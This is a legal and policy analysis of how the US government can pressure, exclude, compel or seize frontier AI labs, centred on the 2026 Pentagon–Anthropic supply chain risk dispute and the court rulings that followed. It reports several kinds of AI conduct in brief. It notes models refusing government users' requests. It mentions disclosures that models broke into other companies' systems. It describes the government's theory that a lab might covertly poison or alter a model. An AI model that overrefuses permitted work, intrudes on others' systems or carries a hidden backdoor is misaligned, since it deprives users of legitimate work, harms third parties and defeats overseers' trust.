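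The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as cyber defence, and much of the order's text fits that description. The order sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate repairs to software flaws, and it tries to get defensive tools to rural hospitals and community banks. Defenders need time to fix flaws before a model that can find them becomes widely available. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The labs had also been sharing models with CAISI for almost two years, which the James Madison Institute took as evidence that early testing needed no new legal authority. The institute also warned that any regulatory choke point would eventually become a tool of political power.

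The testing looks like ordinary cooperation. Labs agreed to it before anyone threatened them, and they get free expert scrutiny. Release decisions are harder to describe as cooperation. In June, one lab resisted requests to withdraw a model and received an export directive, and another limited its launch under pressure. In both cases, the government exercised a power over release that the executive order disclaims. The labs faced some of the burdens of a licensing system without the published criteria and way to appeal that such a system would provide.

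Two cases in one month are not much evidence of a lasting system, and neither reading explains an important gap in the programme. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers in August that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, so they are the ones a security agency should most want to see early and a licensing authority would be least likely to exempt.

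The clearest evidence would come from a lab that declined to take part, released a covered model and suffered no consequences. The government does not name the participants or the covered models, so outsiders might not notice if that happened.

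## Excluding a company that refuses terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Within a week the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, meaning that it considered the company's products a danger to government systems. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, knew of only one earlier use of these laws, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. A federal court in San Francisco has since struck down one designation, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

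### From contract to ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts, adds that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

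In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by directing that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions in his emails to the Pentagon. He said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to cover. The weapons exception is a supplier's warning about its product, while the surveillance exception is closer to a political judgement. It is easier to see why officials resented the latter, because it would stop the government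 from doing something that Congress had not forbidden.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. (Whether the Act gives him that power is a separate question.) The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use even though compelling Anthropic to supply it implied that the Pentagon needed it.

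Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have closed the company. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's computing capacity, are also Pentagon contractors.

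The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

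### What the two laws allow

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010, and section 4713 of title 41, from 2018. Both require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The two laws differ in ways that later mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
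|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any agency covered by the law |
| The risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| What it bars | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
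| Notice to the company | None required by the statute | Before the decision, or afterwards in an urgent case |
| Contractors' unrelated dealings | Not covered | Not covered |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Struck down in August 2026 | Upheld in September 2026 |

Neither law covers a contractor's unrelated business with the excluded company. A contractor might have to remove Claude from a targeting system it builds for the Pentagon, but it could still use Claude to answer its other customers' emails. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no statutory basis, but it did not withdraw the ban, and its lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that when the government wanted comparable restrictions on companies that used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, Congress passed a law to impose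 them.

Contractors may stop using Anthropic's products more widely than the law requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using them altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A large contractor may not know everywhere its staff and suppliers use Claude, and dropping a product is often cheaper than proving it is never used in defence work. The Pentagon also has wide discretion over whom it hires next.

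The president's order to the other agencies had even less legal support. Section 3252 applies only to the Pentagon, and Hegseth could not use section 4713 on another agency's behalf. The Treasury, the State Department and several others stopped using Claude anyway, most of them within hours.

### The San Francisco rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Its other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March she suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

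On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also announced the punishment before making the findings the law required.

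The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without recording any concern about the supply chain. She also cited the government's statement in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract required, and concluded from it that signing would not have prevented the company's exclusion.

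That last step is doubtful because Hegseth had offered Anthropic this way out three days before the designation. His ultimatum is good evidence that he cared about the refusal and not only the publicity, but it does little to show that he feared sabotage, since a company that meant to sabotage its models could have signed anyway.

The government also changed its sabotage theory during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. The company produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems or see users' prompts. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. By the August ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings a customer cannot inspect. The Pentagon and its cloud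 providers test each new version before using it, and the Pentagon decides when to install one.

Lin held that section 3252 applies to covert acts by a hostile party, not to open insistence on a contract term. The Northern District of California ruling also lists procedural failures. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin also found that constitutional due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first.

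The judge rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, for lack of argument, and repeated that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

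On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk, for three reasons:

- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude to prevent it from doing things the company disapproves of.
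- Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

The Pentagon argues that commanders, who answer for an operation, need to know beforehand that their tools will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want an operation to depend on that call. A company may also change its view of which lawful uses are wrong, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. The appeals court majority concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc,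 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The incidents behind the argument look smaller in Lin's account. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned a use of Claude. The company did not try to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to it. The two disputed limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems.

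Still, the majority's concern about trained refusals has some merit, because a customer cannot be sure of finding all of them by testing. But every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the concern is a reason to test any model carefully and only a weak reason to exclude one company.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulation of AI. On due process, it found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Section 4713 allows an agency to give notice afterwards when its head finds an urgent national security interest.

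The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. It is easier to fit a domestic company into "any person" than into "an adversary", and "manipulate" is a milder word than "subvert". But they also came to opposite conclusions about motive from much the same events. Lin's reading fits the public statements better, while the majority's fits the sequence of events, since the demand for new terms came months before the public quarrel. Both motives were probably present, so the legal question is whether the refusal alone would have led to the same punishment. The refusal would very likely have been enough for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it is much harder to believe that a private disagreement over terms would have led to a boycott by every defence contractor.

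Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk, evidently because she thought it did not. (The Clearinghouse summary says she argued that it did, but that must be a slip, since this was the majority's view.) In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Endrias and Rozenshtein say the legislative history is about companies such as Huawei and the Russian firm Kaspersky. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) But Congress wrote "any person", and courts usually prefer the text of a law to its legislative history.

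On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. If the decision stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts and subcontracts, but civilian agencies can use it and contractors can deal with Anthropic on other business.

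### The terms other labs accepted

Within about a day of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. It said it had three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

If OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for terms that it accepted from OpenAI. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it ties the limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, both of which the government can change. On this reading, the two companies prohibited similar uses, but the Pentagon could lift OpenAI's prohibitions by changing its own policy, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's consent to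 lift Anthropic's. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

There is less evidence about whether Google and xAI accepted the standard term. The January directive applied to any contract they signed for AI services. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that they did accept it, but he named no companies, and he was bargaining at the time. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

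### What exclusion achieved

The Pentagon gained no weights, researchers or methods by excluding Anthropic, did not get the contract term it sought, and gave up the use of a model that its secretary had praised. It did free itself from a supplier whose conditions it disliked, but Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Anthropic's lawyer also told the appeals judges in May that the Pentagon could just not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

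The government answered that simply declining to buy Claude would not keep it out of products other contractors supply. This is the best argument for using a supply chain law, since Claude was already in many of those products. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle it. The Pentagon could presumably also have written a ban on Claude into particular contracts, which would have been slower but would not have labeled the company a security threat.

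The designation added a financial cost to refusing. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant, and they assume a much broader ban than the one now in force. But some of the damage came before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

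Anthropic could bear this because most of its customers are elsewhere. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen, which Lin attributed to her injunction. A smaller lab, or one that depended on defence work, might have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Trade associations representing contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. After the appeals court's decision, one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors uncertain. The concern is reasonable because section 4713 also covers other agencies. If the ruling stands, their heads could try to use the section against a supplier that insists on its own terms.

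The threat of exclusion depends on the government having other suppliers it can use. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei on Mythos. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly already using Mythos.

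## US legal powers to compel a lab or take its technology

No US law gives the president a general power to take over an AI company or copy its technology. The government has several narrower powers, which Congress mostly designed for factories, patents and wartime shortages. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel Anthropic. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. It works well for making a company sell what it already sells, but less well the more the government's demand differs from that. A lab's most valuable property is secret, but the other powers mostly cover patents, foreign property or physical plant.

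### Priority orders and allocation

The DPA's compulsory powers are in Title I, and Rozenshtein (2026) divides them into two in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The first lets the government put a priority rating on an order, which the company must then fill before its other orders. The Pentagon does this routinely, including for software. At a lab, a rated order would put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers' when computing capacity ran short. The lab would get its usual price, because the regulations forbid a company to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or to impose different terms. The Act also protects the lab from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

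The second power goes much further. The president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court cited by Rozenshtein, found that governments have barely used it since Korea, so there is little case law on its limits.

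The president has to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which is a low threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without real hardship in the civilian market. But the statute's wording requires these findings only for controls on a material's general distribution among civilians, so an order to a single lab might not need them.

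The priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, so an official could order a model from a lab but not compel an engineer to work on it. The Act's closest equivalent to recruitment is a volunteer pool of industry executives whom the government can call into service. The Act is better suited to obtaining computing capacity, since chips and servers are scarce and one lab can use another's.

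### An Act that keeps expiring

The DPA was in force in early December 2026. Its main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026) extended them to 11 December. The president signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Trump used the Act in October, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

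A lab would still have some obligations if the Defense Production Act lapsed. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably place new rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few provisions never expire, including the protection from damages claims.

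A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and restrict Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies that the government has declared. The president can declare a national emergency himself, which weakens the restriction. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. In March, the same committee rejected, by 25 votes to 16, an amendment from Representative Sam Liccardo that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies for limiting high-risk uses of their technology (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026).

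### Three things the Pentagon could have demanded

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up the guardrails on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). That could mean dropping the contract's limits or retraining the model to remove its refusals. A milder demand is that the company keep supplying what it already supplies.

#### Deliver the existing model

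The government could easily have defended a priority order for Claude on Anthropic's own terms. Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, and the priority power is meant for getting an existing service delivered faster.

The government's power to order a copy of the weights is more doubtful. Labs generally sell access to a model and keep the weights, and the regulations let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could argue that a copy on its own servers is the same product, delivered differently. That argument is stronger for a model already running on classified networks than for one that has never left the lab.

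The First Amendment would be little help to Anthropic here, because the company would be selling a customer the same product, with the same limits, that it had sold before.

#### Supply it without usage limits

This was probably the real demand, and both sides had decent arguments under the statute. The government could argue that Claude is the same model, with the same weights, whether or not a contract limits its use. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them, so the Pentagon was asking for a new product. The regulations also let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", again unless the Commerce Department intervenes. Anthropic had never dropped its two bans for any military customer, which made them look like regular terms.

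The government's better argument rests on the allocation power, because Congress let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably favours the government, though he quotes the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk". That reading may give the word "conditions" too much weight. Allocating something ordinarily means deciding who gets how much of a limited supply, and the Pentagon lacked permission for two uses of Claude, not an adequate supply of it. A court could reasonably doubt that a power to ration services extends to rewriting a licence.

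The government would have the advantage on free speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal money. The rule governed what the schools did, and they remained free to criticise the military. Anthropic could likewise have supplied Claude while continuing to object. Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the company in August concerned punishment for its public statements, so it does not settle whether the government could compel a sale.

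#### Retrain it

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. That description fits only a demand for retraining, which is the demand with the weakest legal basis.

Retraining a model looks much more like making a new product than relicensing it does. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have claimed that the Defense Production Act (DPA) can make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress should have stated such a drastic power clearly and did not. Courts have also become suspicious of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes, an attitude known as the major questions doctrine. The government has one textual argument, that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical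 technology item, but it would have to persuade a court that removing safeguards counts as such development.

Rozenshtein compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The DPA expressly allows compulsion, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case, but it would still be asking a company to build something its product was designed to prevent.

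Retraining also raises the most serious free speech question of the three. If choosing how a model should behave is an editorial decision, an order to remove its refusals makes the developer express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Anthropic's case would be weaker for a model that only the Pentagon could query, since the public would not mistake its answers for the company's opinions. The company could still argue that training a model, like writing a speech, is expressive regardless of the audience.

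If the Pentagon already held the weights, it might avoid much of this argument by ordering Anthropic to permit modification and then doing the fine-tuning itself. Nobody at the company would have to write or train anything, and the dispute would again be about copying and contract terms, where the government has a stronger case.

#### A threat that no court tested

Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) confirmed that the Pentagon never invoked the DPA against Anthropic. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the Friday deadline. It designated the company a supply chain risk instead. If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, and asked a court within days to suspend the order.

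Rozenshtein suggests that the uncertainty may have been the purpose, since a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without a ruling. That is plausible for the DPA in general, and other labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by then. But Anthropic refused two days after the threat, which suggests that an untested power gives less leverage over a company that can afford to litigate and expects a fair chance of winning.

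### Demanding information

Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president demand reports, subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, to the extent needed to administer the Act. The company gets no payment for complying. If it asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish what it provides unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. As written, this power continues for two years after the Act lapses.

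President Biden used the Defense Production Act for AI in October 2023. His executive order required developers of very large models (those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations) to report their training activities, the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave, who possessed the weights, and how the weights were protected. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights, but Republicans still called it an overreach. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

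The reporting duties therefore ended with the order, but the statutory power remained, so a later president could impose similar duties by signing a new order. Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But a power to obtain information does not let the government stop a release or use a model. Officials could question researchers under oath about a training method and get accurate answers, but still be unable to repeat it.

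### Using patents without permission

Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the government can use any patented invention without the owner's permission. It needs no emergency or formal finding. The owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", which usually means a royalty, but cannot get an order stopping the use. The same protection covers contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent, so a federal agency could have one lab use another's patented method. The contractor would still need a licence to use the method for commercial customers.

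The government can also use the section as a threat. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved its price to the government. Other manufacturers knew how to make the drug and could supply it.

Frontier labs are in a different position because they patent so little of their main work. Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyright, which would let the government use a lab's training code if it had a copy. The section has no such rule for trade secrets, and it does not require an owner to hand anything over or explain how a technology works. The studies of compulsory patent licensing suggest that even a company with full permission needs time to learn how to use a rival's invention.

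### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a private invention from becoming public. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can review the application, and if one concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. While the order is in force, the inventor may not publish the invention or apply for a patent abroad, and the patent office cannot grant the US patent. Orders last a year, and the government can renew them indefinitely. About 6,000 were in force in recent years, many on inventions the government had paid for.

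An inventor can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. The damage is hard to prove because the inventor has to show what the invention would have earned in a market it never reached.

The best evidence on how secrecy orders affect invention comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued them for about 11,200 applications. They were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross traced what the affected companies patented afterwards, both in the technology classes where they had received orders and in others, and how much later inventors built on the secret inventions.

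Gross found that the companies shifted their patenting away from the affected classes until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also reduced and delayed inventions that built on the hidden ones, and it held back commercial use, but it seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view. The military chose the inventions it thought most important rather than a random sample, and demand for military technology fell abruptly in 1945. Comparing the same companies across classes reduces these problems but probably doesn't eliminate them.

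A secrecy order requires a patent application, so it would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, which file few. Google, which files hundreds, is more exposed. If the government began imposing orders on AI methods, Gross's results suggest that companies would keep their inventions out of the patent system, and officials would no longer see them. An order also leaves the technology with the lab. It restricts what the lab may tell other people but does not give the government a working model.

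### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property involved. Presidents mostly use the Act for sanctions. The government has rarely had to compensate owners for freezing their assets, because courts have generally treated a freeze as regulation, not a taking.

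The president could use this law to stop a lab from serving certain foreign customers, or to freeze a foreign fund's shares in it. A government lawyer might argue that foreign shareholders give a foreigner an interest in everything the lab owns, but that would be a very broad reading of the Act. The Act allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreigners who took part, so it offers no obvious way to take weights from an American company.

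The Supreme Court has also limited the Act, striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs shortly before the dispute with Anthropic. Rozenshtein reads the decision as an application of the major questions doctrine. Seizing an AI lab under a law that does not mention domestic companies would invite the same objection.

### Why the president needs Congress to seize a lab

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that the president had no power of his own to seize private property, even to keep an army supplied, and that Congress had not given him that power for this purpose. In 1947, Congress had considered authorizing seizures to deal with strikes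 but decided against it.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. Under it, a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority and weakest when he acts against its expressed or implied will. In 1952 the DPA contained a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who used the DPA to seize a lab today would therefore be relying on a statute that no longer grants the power to requisition property.

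Some other laws still allow seizure. Under the Selective Service Act, the president can place a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for nuclear work. If a company refuses to fill the order, the government can take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and pay fair compensation. This is probably the closest thing in US law to a power to nationalise a defence supplier. But a general-purpose model is hardly a product exclusively for the armed forces, and the section covers physical facilities. The government might be able to take a data centre this way, but it would still need people to run it.

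Congress could fill the gap by passing a statute, as it did when it threatened to take the Wrights' aircraft patents. The main constraint would then be the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A law that forced owners to transfer shares would raise a separate constitutional objection.

### Trade secrets as property

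In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret recognised by state law is property under the Fifth Amendment, as a mill is. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides in order to sell them. A change in the law then let the agency use the data when considering competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. A trade secret's value lies in the owner's right to exclude others from the information, and the owner loses that right once they have it.

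Monsanto nevertheless won only in part. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so using that data for competitors' benefit could be a taking. Monsanto submitted data before and after those years knowing it had no such guarantee.

A lab's legal protection would therefore depend largely on the terms on which it shared its technology with the government. A lab that shared weights under a written promise of confidentiality would have a good claim if the government passed them to a rival, but one that shared them under a law allowing disclosure might have none. Even so, Congress could not necessarily require every lab to surrender its weights as a condition of doing business. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could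 demand part of the crop.

The Monsanto ruling also means that a court will normally let a taking go ahead if Congress has authorised it and the owner can sue for payment. A lab could therefore block a seizure that had no statutory basis. If Congress had authorised the seizure, the lab would have to sue for money afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims, which can take years to decide such a case.

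### Pricing the weights of a frontier model

Courts usually set compensation at what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. They measure the owner's loss, regardless of how useful the property is to the government. For land, courts can look at recent sales nearby. Labs almost never sell the weights of their best models, so a court would have no comparable price. Investors' valuations do not help much either. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, but that figure covered its staff, customers and future models as well as Claude.

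A court would probably have to estimate what the model would have earned, and frontier models lose value quickly as newer ones appear. The estimate would depend heavily on the speed of that loss. Suppose the government seizes a model's only copy, and the model would have earned $1 billion after costs in the next three months. If earnings then halved each quarter, they would total $2 billion ($1 billion + $500 million + $250 million and so on). The table gives the value of the remaining earnings, in millions of dollars, under this assumption and two others, ignoring interest.

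| Share of earnings kept from one quarter to the next | On the day of seizure | Six months later | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1,333 | 83 | 5 |
| Half | 2,000 | 500 | 125 |
| Three-quarters | 4,000 | 2,250 | 1,266 |

The lab's expert would argue for the bottom row and the government's expert for the top row. Their figures for the day of seizure differ by a factor of three, and both experts would be guessing about models that other companies had not yet released. The court would award the value on the day of seizure, so in the middle case taxpayers would owe $2 billion for something worth $125 million a year later. The government could pay less by waiting to seize, but it would get an older model.

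Copying the weights would change the sum, because the lab could go on selling. If the government kept its copy secret and used it only for its own work, the lab would lose little beyond the fees the government would have paid. If the government gave the copy to a competitor who then took a tenth of the lab's earnings, the loss in the middle case would be $200 million. The loss would be larger if the competitor learned enough from the weights to catch up, and that damage would be very hard to measure.

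Taking over a whole lab would cost the government more than taking its parts separately. When the government takes only physical property, it normally owes nothing for the business the owner can no longer run there. But during the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that compensation had to include the value of the customers the company could not serve during the takeover. In a lab, the equivalent value is largely the expectation that the same researchers will build the next model. If they resigned because of the takeover, the government could owe compensation for that expectation without getting the model.

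## Government leverage over research staff in the United States

Outside a military draft, the US government cannot order a researcher to work for it. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude, and courts do not force employees to carry out contracts for personal services. The last draft ended in 1973, and Congress would have to pass a law to start another. Labs cannot hold on to researchers by contract either, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

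The US government controls who may see classified information, which foreigners may work in the country and, to some extent, what technology those foreigners may see there. Officials can use these powers to keep someone off a project or out of the country, but not to make anyone do research, so their influence depends on how much a researcher wants to stay on the project or in the country. China can also stop AI staff from travelling abroad.

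### Security clearances

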